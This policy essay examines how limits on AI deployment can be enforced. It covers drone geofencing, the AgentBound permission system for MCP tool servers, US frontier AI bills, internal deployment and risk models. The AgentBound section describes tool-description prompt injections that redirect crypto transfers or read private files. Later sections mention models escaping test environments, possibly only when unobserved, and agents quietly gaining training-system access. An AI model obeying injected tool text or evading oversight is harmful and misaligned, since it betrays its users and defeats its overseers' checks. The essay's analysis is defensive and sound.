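The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires most drones to broadcast their identity, their location and the position of the pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, which travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, but only the authorities can match a drone's identification number to its registered owner. A drone with the equipment built in tests its transmitter before each flight and won't take off if the test fails. The FAA began full enforcement of this remote identification rule in March 2024. Recreational flights by drones of 250 g or less are exempt.

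A police officer with a receiver can identify a drone in seconds if it broadcasts its identity as required. The receiver can't detect a drone that illegally fails to broadcast, so measuring compliance takes a second kind of sensor, such as radar. Suppose radar detects 100 apparent drones over a city and receivers pick up broadcasts from 70. The other 30 may include illegal flights, exempt flights, drones beyond the receivers' range and birds mistaken for drones. The FAA's 2026 strategy report gives no compliance rate.

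In a 2024 report on drones' remote identification signals, GAO found that the local police forces it interviewed knew little about the system or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA can fine a drone pilot up to $75,000 for a violation, but a large fine deters few pilots if the local police don't know how to find them. The FAA now plans to create a specialised inspector workforce for drones.

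Geofencing is software that stops a drone from taking off in a restricted area or flying into one. DJI, the Chinese company that has long dominated the consumer drone market, introduced it voluntarily more than a decade ago. In January 2025, DJI stopped blocking flights into restricted zones in the United States, as it had already done in much of Europe. Pilots now see a warning they can dismiss.

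DJI argued that the pilot is responsible for obeying airspace rules, that the FAA had never required geofencing and that remote identification now gave the authorities a way to enforce the law. Those are fair points about who should decide where a drone flies. A hard block also obstructs people with permission to fly, such as a fire brigade near an airport. But Brendan Schulman, who once led DJI's policy team, objected that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. A warning helps a pilot who hasn't checked the airspace, but it doesn't stop one who is willing to ignore it.

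Four days before the announcement, a small DJI drone punched a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Los Angeles fires. The drone's pilot pleaded guilty. The pilot's lawyer said the pilot had relied on DJI's geofencing and that it had failed. If so, the geofencing made matters worse by giving the pilot a reason not to check the airspace.

No law had required DJI to block its drones from entering restricted zones, so the company could remove the block from a large share of the country's drones without asking a regulator. Any maker can do the same with a limit that exists only in its software. European law requires less than DJI used to do voluntarily. Drones in classes C1 to C3 must be able to warn the pilot about restricted zones but don't have to stop at the boundary. A drafter who wants an AI system to stay out of a place has to specify whether the product must warn the operator or block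 entry, and who may remove the block.

### Permission lists outside the model

Instructions can forbid an agent to open certain files, but an attacker may be able to get the agent to ignore them. If the operating system blocks access instead, the files stay closed even if the agent tries to open them.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, built a system of this kind for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. Each set of tools is provided by a small program called an MCP server, which typically runs with all the rights of the computer's user. A malicious weather server can therefore also read that user's private files. AgentBound restricts the server in four steps.

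1. The server's developer supplies a manifest, a list of what the server needs, chosen from a fixed vocabulary that includes reading files, making outgoing connections, running system commands and using the camera.
2. The user turns each general entry into a specific permission, such as read-only access to one folder or a connection to one web address.
3. The server starts inside a container, a closed-off part of the computer, with no rights except those the user has granted. A firewall blocks every other address.
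4. If the agent asks for something outside the manifest, AgentBound stops the run.

Bühler and colleagues had software read the code of 296 popular servers and draft a manifest for each, listing the permissions it needs. Most of the terms come from Android's app permissions. About 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files. Because most servers need network access, an inspector learns little from seeing it on a manifest and has to check which specific addresses the server may contact.

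The researchers sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers, and about three-quarters never replied. The reported accuracy of 80.9% represents 17 approvals from the 21 developers who gave a clear verdict, which is consistent with a true rate from about 60% to 92%. The software did better in a closer check, in which two of the researchers wrote their own manifests for 48 servers and it agreed with 787 of their 816 yes-or-no judgments. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the software had left out something the researchers thought necessary, which would usually stop a tool from working. In the other six, it made the more dangerous mistake of giving a server access it didn't need.

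In the security tests, one server tried to steal a digital key that opens other computers. Without AgentBound, it read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with the list's full restrictions it couldn't read it either. AgentBound also stopped a map tool that secretly switched to an attacker's address.

AgentBound's permission list stopped nine attacks, including every one that targeted files, settings or connections beyond what the server was allowed. It failed against a clock tool whose description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to an attacker's address. The agent was allowed to make transfers and used the permitted channel, so the list had nothing to block. For the same reason, a permission list can keep an agent away from an infusion pump but can't detect a wrong dose sent to a pump the agent is allowed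 to use.

Enforcing the limits adds too little delay to justify giving agents full access instead. Starting a server took up to about 400 milliseconds longer, and each later operation took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 on Linux.

A regulator should worry more about who controls the settings. In the tests, one person who knew the system granted the permissions, whereas ordinary users may approve whatever appears on the screen. A flaw in Docker, the container software, could let an attacker escape the container. The owner of the computer can also run the server without AgentBound. The design protects an operator from bad tools. Protecting the public from a bad operator would require the operator to hand control of the settings to someone else, for instance by having the equipment supplier lock them.

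A drafter could then tie the list to capability. For example, any model could read a water company's maintenance records, but a model whose hacking ability exceeds a set threshold could never have permission to run system commands on a computer linked to the pumps.

### Four ways a limit fails

**A maker can declare a lower class than its product belongs in.** A carmaker can say its software is designed for a driver who supervises it, and a device maker can sell a sensor as a wellness product. This is hard to spot because the product matches its paperwork. An inspector has to ignore the label and test what the product does in every mode a customer can switch on, and the regulator needs the power to reclassify it. Some thresholds are harder to evade. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the American bills compared below, measured a developer's spending together with its affiliates'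 over three years, so a company couldn't escape the threshold by moving research into a subsidiary.

An update can raise a system's capability after approval. To help prevent this, the approval would record a software fingerprint of the model and its settings, and the machine would run only a version that matched. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. This works for software inside the machine. For a model on a remote server, the inspector would need the host to certify which version it is running.

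A permission list gives some protection even when nobody notices that a tool has been updated. In one attack from the AgentBound tests, a tool worked as expected until the user trusted it, then changed its own description to make the agent read private files. The permission list had not changed, so it still blocked access to them.

A cheap robot with a weak processor may be controlled by a frontier model running remotely, which an inspector couldn't discover by weighing the robot or examining its chip. Disconnecting the robot from the network and seeing which functions stop working would show that it depends on a remote system, but not how capable that system is. A firewall has a similar weakness, because one approved address may give access to a dozen models. The rule should therefore count every model the device can reach, and the host should have to block the device from using any model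 above the capability limit.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once an operator has downloaded it, and no host can cut off access by closing the operator's account. The operator can retrain the model, rename it and run it on a machine with no outside connection.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, from the news site The Record, describes a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. Companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to customise and good at the work. The chairmen call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

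This is a political document by lawmakers who see China as a rival, and widespread use is evidence of dependence, not of harm. The remedy is still interesting because it amounts to a surface rule based on a model's country of origin. The government can enforce it on contractors through audits and the threat of losing the contract, without recalling anything. But replacing Chinese open models with American ones would not solve the recall problem, because if a dangerous fault turned up in an American open-weight model, its developer couldn't withdraw the copies either.

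### Powers in the American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for frontier AI that Congress had in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
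| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who checks the model | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve it | It must meet government safety standards |

MONITOR is the newest of the introduced bills; Targeted News Service carried Senator Schiff's announcement of it on 3 December. SAFE AI is still a discussion draft and is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Representative Sara Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

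The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the most detailed account of an emergency power. It covers the July version of FRONTIER, which Trahan has since revised. Under that version, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

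Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for failing to report. The bill's top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. For the smallest company in that tier, the daily penalty for a single violation would be more than twice its daily revenue.

This power would be of limited use in enforcing a surface rule, for two reasons. It covers only catastrophic risks, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident, so an agent that gave fatal doses to three patients wouldn't qualify. An order also binds the developer, so it could stop further releases of an open-weight model but not the copies people already have. A separate House bill from July, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would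 let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, but such an order presumably wouldn't stop existing copies either.

The July text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but it expressly preserved rules on how people use and deploy AI. So a state could still have told a hospital which models it may connect to its pumps.

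SAFE AI would grant the widest powers. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of the work. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. By comparison, OpenAI released Astra in 2026 less than a month after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in the model.

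Testing before release also requires enough staff. If a regulator has ten evaluators and 30 models arrive in a month, it must either delay safe products or test less thoroughly. If the law lets developers proceed when the regulator misses a deadline, models can be released before their tests are finished. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a company blueprint that would strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator but also override state laws, so more would depend on one agency's capacity.

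Requiring developers to report every time a model escapes its test environment gives them a reason to train models that don't try. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on FRONTIER, points out that this training might instead produce a model that tries only when nobody is watching. Reported escapes would fall in both cases, so a regulator would need surprise tests or access to the developer's monitoring to tell them apart.

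### Models that companies use only internally

AI systems that a company uses internally are among the hardest to inspect. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined the EU AI Act, the Californian and New York laws on frontier AI, and a 2025 federal bill, as they stood in January 2026. Internal systems often have fewer safeguards than public ones and can do more, such as change the company's code or start training another model, but customers and outside researchers don't see them misbehave.

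They found three gaps, one of which is uncertain scope. The EU Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it builds and uses solely for scientific research. It may be hard to tell whether a research assistant that also maintains the company's servers still qualifies for the exemption. California and New York explicitly cover internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Under the federal bill, regulators could act only once a company released a model to outsiders.

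Timing is another difficulty in enforcing limits. Internal models can change continuously, without the version numbers and release dates that would prompt a new assessment. California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use but don't define which changes in between require a new disclosure. OpenAI restricted, tested and released Astra in a period short enough to fall between two such summaries. In the EU, a provider must reassess a systemic-risk model after a "material" change, but the provider decides what counts as material.

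Finally, regulators lack information. Those in California and New York receive summaries of risk but not the test data behind them, and neither state's law provides an independent way to verify what a company reports. The federal bill would have let officials demand code, data and model weights, but only from a company they already knew to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear power stations, where inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

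The newer proposals address some of this. SAFE AI's resident evaluators would test models before internal use. The July version of FRONTIER would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and let the commerce secretary suspend that use. MONITOR's main check applies only to models that a company wants to release, so it would not have covered the main model behind OpenAI's July incident. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could narrow the information gap if companies have to show them the internal systems as well as the policies for running them.

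Whistleblowers can also help enforce the limits. An engineer who knows that an agent has quietly gained access to the training system may be the only person who can tell a regulator in time. Network isolation like OpenAI's is just as hard for an outsider to confirm. In Kwon and Casper's comparison, California's law protects certain employees who report problems, but New York's does not.

### Which surfaces are easy to police

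Limits are easiest to enforce on fixed machines at licensed sites, such as pumps in a waterworks or scanners in a hospital. There are few of them, inspectors know where they are, and the operator can lose its licence for breaking the rules. If a rule forbids a network link, an inspector can check for cables and radios. Building the limit into the equipment works best. A mechanical stop keeps a valve from opening too far whichever model sends the command, so nobody has to identify the model.

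Limits on robotaxis are nearly as easy to enforce, because the vehicles carry number plates, a few companies run them on public roads, and a regulator can ground a fleet. A hosted frontier model is also fairly easy to restrict if the limit concerns which customers and functions it serves, since the host can apply such a limit to everyone at once. The host is much less able to enforce a rule about what a customer has connected the model to.

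Limits on drones are hard to enforce, even though drones fly in plain view, because anyone can launch one from a car park and be gone ten minutes later. Limits in homes are even harder to enforce. A regulator can test a toy or household robot before it goes on sale, but few people would accept the intrusion of routine inspections to check what a family later connects to it, so regulators have to direct almost all enforcement at makers and sellers.

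Limits on AI agents in office software are hard to enforce because an agent's permissions may change several times a day, legitimate changes look like illegitimate ones, and a breach leaves no visible trace in the building. Random inspections would catch few breaches. Regulators would catch more by requiring logs that operators can't alter, at least among firms that use outside hosts and suppliers.

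Open-weight models on private hardware and models that a developer runs only for itself are the hardest to police, because whoever controls the model also controls the evidence. Resident inspectors could realistically cover the handful of frontier developers, but not the many thousands of people who may have downloaded an open model. For open models, a regulator has to protect the services that a model might try to use, such as banks that accept payment instructions, laboratories that synthesise DNA to order, and waterworks that operate valves. Each can refuse commands from a system it hasn't approved without knowing where the model is or who is running it.

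## Checking whether the limits follow the risk

A waterworks can refuse commands from any AI system it hasn't approved, but this prevents harm only if the systems it turns away are more dangerous than the ones it admits. To check that, a regulator needs at least a rough estimate of the harm each system could do.

### A simple model of expected harm

The expected harm in a year is the number of deployments (*N*), times the chance that each one causes harm (*p*), times the severity of that harm (*S*):

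*H* = *N* × *p* × *S*

In the invented examples below, one serious injury has a severity of 1.

| Invented case | Deployments | Yearly chance of harm in each | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text service, counted by user | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 10 |
| Warehouse robots | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The same robots moving tanks of chlorine | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
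| Chlorine robots with a more reliable model | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1 |
| Extra harm if the text service adopts a model that can help make weapons | 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 | 100 |

Each warehouse robot is 1,000 times as dangerous as each user's account, yet the text service does 100 times as much harm in total. The robots do more total harm once a robot accident is more than 100 times as severe as a case of harm from the text service, as it is with chlorine. If a more capable model made the robots' mistakes far less frequent, the text service would again do more harm. But in the text service, a more capable model could add to the harm by helping a few users do something much worse than before.

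A regulator may still reasonably be stricter with each robot than with each account. If one person works beside each robot, that person's yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and they probably had no say in installing the robot.

The formula gives an average, which can hide the chance that many systems fail together. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a faulty update makes every warehouse robot injure someone. That adds one expected injury a year, ten times the routine figure, but most fleets would have no record of such a failure. The formula also leaves out the harm a system prevents. Waymo's driverless cars injure people, but less often than human drivers do over the same distance.

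### Restricting the harmless and missing the dangerous

A limit can restrict a harmless system or miss a dangerous one. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls the first kind of rule overinclusive and the second underinclusive. A 55 mph speed limit has both faults, since some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous, but drivers and police can apply it much more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

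The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Let *q* be the chance that a system is dangerous, *L* the loss from admitting a dangerous one, and *B* the benefit lost by restricting a harmless one. Restricting the system is worthwhile if *qL* > (1 − *q*)*B*, that is, if *q* > *B*/(*B* + *L*). If admitting a dangerous system does 99 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, the regulator should restrict any system with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the two errors are equally harmful, the cutoff is 50%.

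A surface rule might bar AI from controlling medical equipment, a capability rule might bar frontier models everywhere, and a combined rule might set a minimum and maximum capability for each surface.

| Invented system | Danger | Surface alone | Capability alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, well-tested model running a pump with a mechanical dose limit | Low | Wrongly barred | Allowed | Allowed |
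| Small, untested model setting doses without a limit | High | Barred | Missed | Barred |
| Frontier model summarising public reports, with no tools | Low | Allowed | Wrongly barred | Allowed |
| Frontier model open to the public and able to help make a weapon | High | Missed | Barred | Barred |
| Ordinary chatbot giving slightly bad medical advice to 100 million people | High in total | Missed | Missed | Missed |

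The combined rule does best, but it requires more testing and more judgement from inspectors. It still misses the popular chatbot, because neither the surface nor the model looks dangerous unless you consider how many people use it. A drafter could cover this case by adding duties for systems with more than a certain number of users. EU law already lets the Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

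### Are text-only systems low risk?

Rules often treat systems that only produce text as among the safer kinds. Experiments on persuasion test that assumption well, because persuasion requires only words.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

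The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, canvassers recruited from one of the charity's former fundraising firms raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI system raised it by 21 pence.

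The AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from the volume of information they supply. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion.

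A regulator could therefore limit the length and speed of a campaign chatbot's messages without measuring how persuasive the model is. The limit would also make an honest chatbot less informative, and it wouldn't stop a campaign from holding millions of slow conversations at once.

Outside an experiment, few people agree to spend a quarter of an hour letting a machine try to change their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

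- a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up;
- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of such persuasion in the real world. That is less reassuring than the experiment's result, because a covert campaign would be hard for outsiders to detect.

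A small effect can still matter in a large service. A shift of 1 percentage point among 10 million users would be 100,000 people, enough to decide a close vote. But a changed opinion isn't a harm in itself, and persuading someone to support a children's charity may do some good. The evidence therefore justifies looking at a text service's reach and purpose before putting it in the lowest tier, but not treating every chatbot as dangerous.

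### Is advice safer than action?

A system that only advises should be safer than one that acts, because a person can reject bad advice. How much safer depends on how often people reject it. Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time. If its users reject nine out of ten wrong recommendations, they act on a wrong one in 0.1% of cases. If they reject just one in ten, they do so in 0.9% of cases, which is little better than letting the system act alone.

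People can be poor at noticing bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Two of the advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option, and they multiplied the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called one of these two advisers helpful, and 79% called the other helpful.

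Those advisers were misleading on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people accept honest mistakes. But it does show that a regulator shouldn't treat user satisfaction as evidence of sound advice.

People may also argue less with a machine than with another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant debated a language model, but some believed it was a human. Participants who knew it was an AI system argued back less and were more easily persuaded. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI system's position was fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless.

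Advice can also change what people do without improving their understanding. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and the conversations changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. But their grasp of economic concepts hardly changed, so they were probably no better able to judge the advice. Spending less may well have been sensible for many of them, but when a popular assistant's advice is mistaken, it could reach millions of households at once.

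### The Minab strike

The most serious recent dispute about AI advice concerns a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still hadn't released its investigation's findings by 26 November.

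Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that too much reliance on Maven was one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated satellite images. In their account, summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), an old record listed the site as a military facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it isn't clear why.

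Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts. They said analysts missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, and that an AI system would probably not have made the same mistake. One analyst did notice changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Officials cited by the New York Times also called the strike "human error", according to the news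 site Futurism.

Reports also differ on the role of Anthropic's model Claude. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently didn't play a decisive role in selecting the target. Both reports could be accurate, since a model can suggest most of the targets on a list without being the reason a particular one was selected.

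The American government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in March that he believed Iran had hit the school, and later that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that American forces hadn't done everything feasible to verify the target. The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report.

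David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision in the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, Maven's role was advisory, and a rule restricting only systems that can fire by themselves wouldn't have covered it.

Human approval could have prevented the strike only if someone had the time and a reason to check the site. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team in the Defense Department reviewed the site beforehand. In one 40-hour week, 25 people could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so an hour might well have been enough to identify it.

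Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. A rule for advisory systems could set a minimum review time and require a second person to check the source data without seeing the system's recommendation. If a user can't check the advice before acting on it, the rule should treat the system as if it directly controlled the missile or pump.

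### Does a physical body add risk?

In Sun and colleagues' robot experiment, leading models complied with unsafe requests about three times as often when they controlled a simulated robot as when a user asked them for written instructions.

The gap in actual harm could be wider, because someone still has to follow written instructions. If one person in ten did so, the 27 answers that the models gave per 100 requests would lead to about three dangerous acts. The robot would carry out roughly 80. For the same requests, it would be about 30 times as dangerous. (The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a simulated arm may succeed at tasks that a real one would fumble.)

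The software-tool tests in *Behavior Beyond Text* suggest that part of this increase comes from the ability to act, with or without a body. A rule that covered only robots would miss software agents that comply more readily when they can call a tool.

A physical body also gives an AI system more ways to fail. Motors wear out, sensors get dirty and people walk into the machine's path. Makers recalled AI medical devices with hardware far more often than software-only ones.

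But a body also limits harm in ways that software doesn't. A robot can only hit people within its reach, and a drone under 250 g carries little energy whatever program flies it. A company can give another million users access to a chatbot in an afternoon, while another million robots would take years to build. A physical body justifies stricter checks on each machine, but that doesn't mean all robots together do more harm than all chatbots.

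### Rules that drift from their purpose

A limit that follows the risk when lawmakers adopt it may later stop doing so. LawAI describes how this happened to American export controls on supercomputers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers improved, it raised the threshold six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the controls no longer stopped anyone from getting that computing power. The government still used the same measure until 2006.

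LawAI also expects limits on training compute to match the risk less closely over time, covering more harmless models as computing gets cheaper and missing dangerous ones as training gets more efficient. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5.

Rules about places can also fail in this way. In a 1967 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so it didn't break the treaty. The two countries did not agree on wording that covered such missiles until 1979.

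A hospital could get around a badly worded surface rule in much the same way. If the rule barred AI systems from controlling pumps, the hospital could have a model write the dose to a file and an ordinary program set the pump from that file. A better rule would cover any system whose output can change what the pump does without an independent human check.

Wording can also be too broad. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so loosely that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

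LawAI recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, checking regularly whether the rule still serves that purpose, and updating it quickly if it doesn't. It acknowledges that agencies often treat such reviews as box-ticking, and that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. Fast updates are possible. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department announced a rule against chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with earlier export controls. The rule took effect in less than a week, but it came a year after the earlier controls.

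A review would be more useful if it looked for limits that are too strict as well as limits that are too loose. The regulator could count serious incidents involving systems below the limit, and check whether systems it has turned away are operating safely elsewhere. It should also record near misses, since serious incidents may be too rare to reveal a problem before the next review.

### When the capability estimate is wrong

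The best argument for surface limits is that they can cap the damage even if nobody has measured capability correctly. Stix and colleagues start with such limits for a similar reason.

Suppose a regulator believes that the chlorine robots in the earlier example have a 1 in 1 million chance of an accident each year, but the real figure is 1 in 10,000. The expected harm would be 100 instead of 1. If the robots could carry only containers too small to injure more than one person, the same mistake would raise the expected harm from 0.001 to 0.1, which is a thousandth of the increase in the first case.

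A cap also helps if many systems fail together. If a bank limits each of a firm's 1,000 agents to €500 a day, the firm can't lose more than €500,000 a day through them, however bad the model is. The bank has to enforce the limit itself, because an agent might be able to change a setting in the firm's own software.

Caps also have drawbacks. A mechanical stop set low enough to prevent every overdose might keep some patients from getting the dose they need. A cap on a system may also not restrict the people around it, so an agent that can't send €10,000 may still persuade the firm's treasurer to send it.

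The damage a public chat service can cause has no comparable maximum, because users can copy its answers and act on them anywhere. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, cutting its access to motors and networks won't limit that damage. The regulator then has to rely on a capability ceiling, however uncertain the measurement of capability is.
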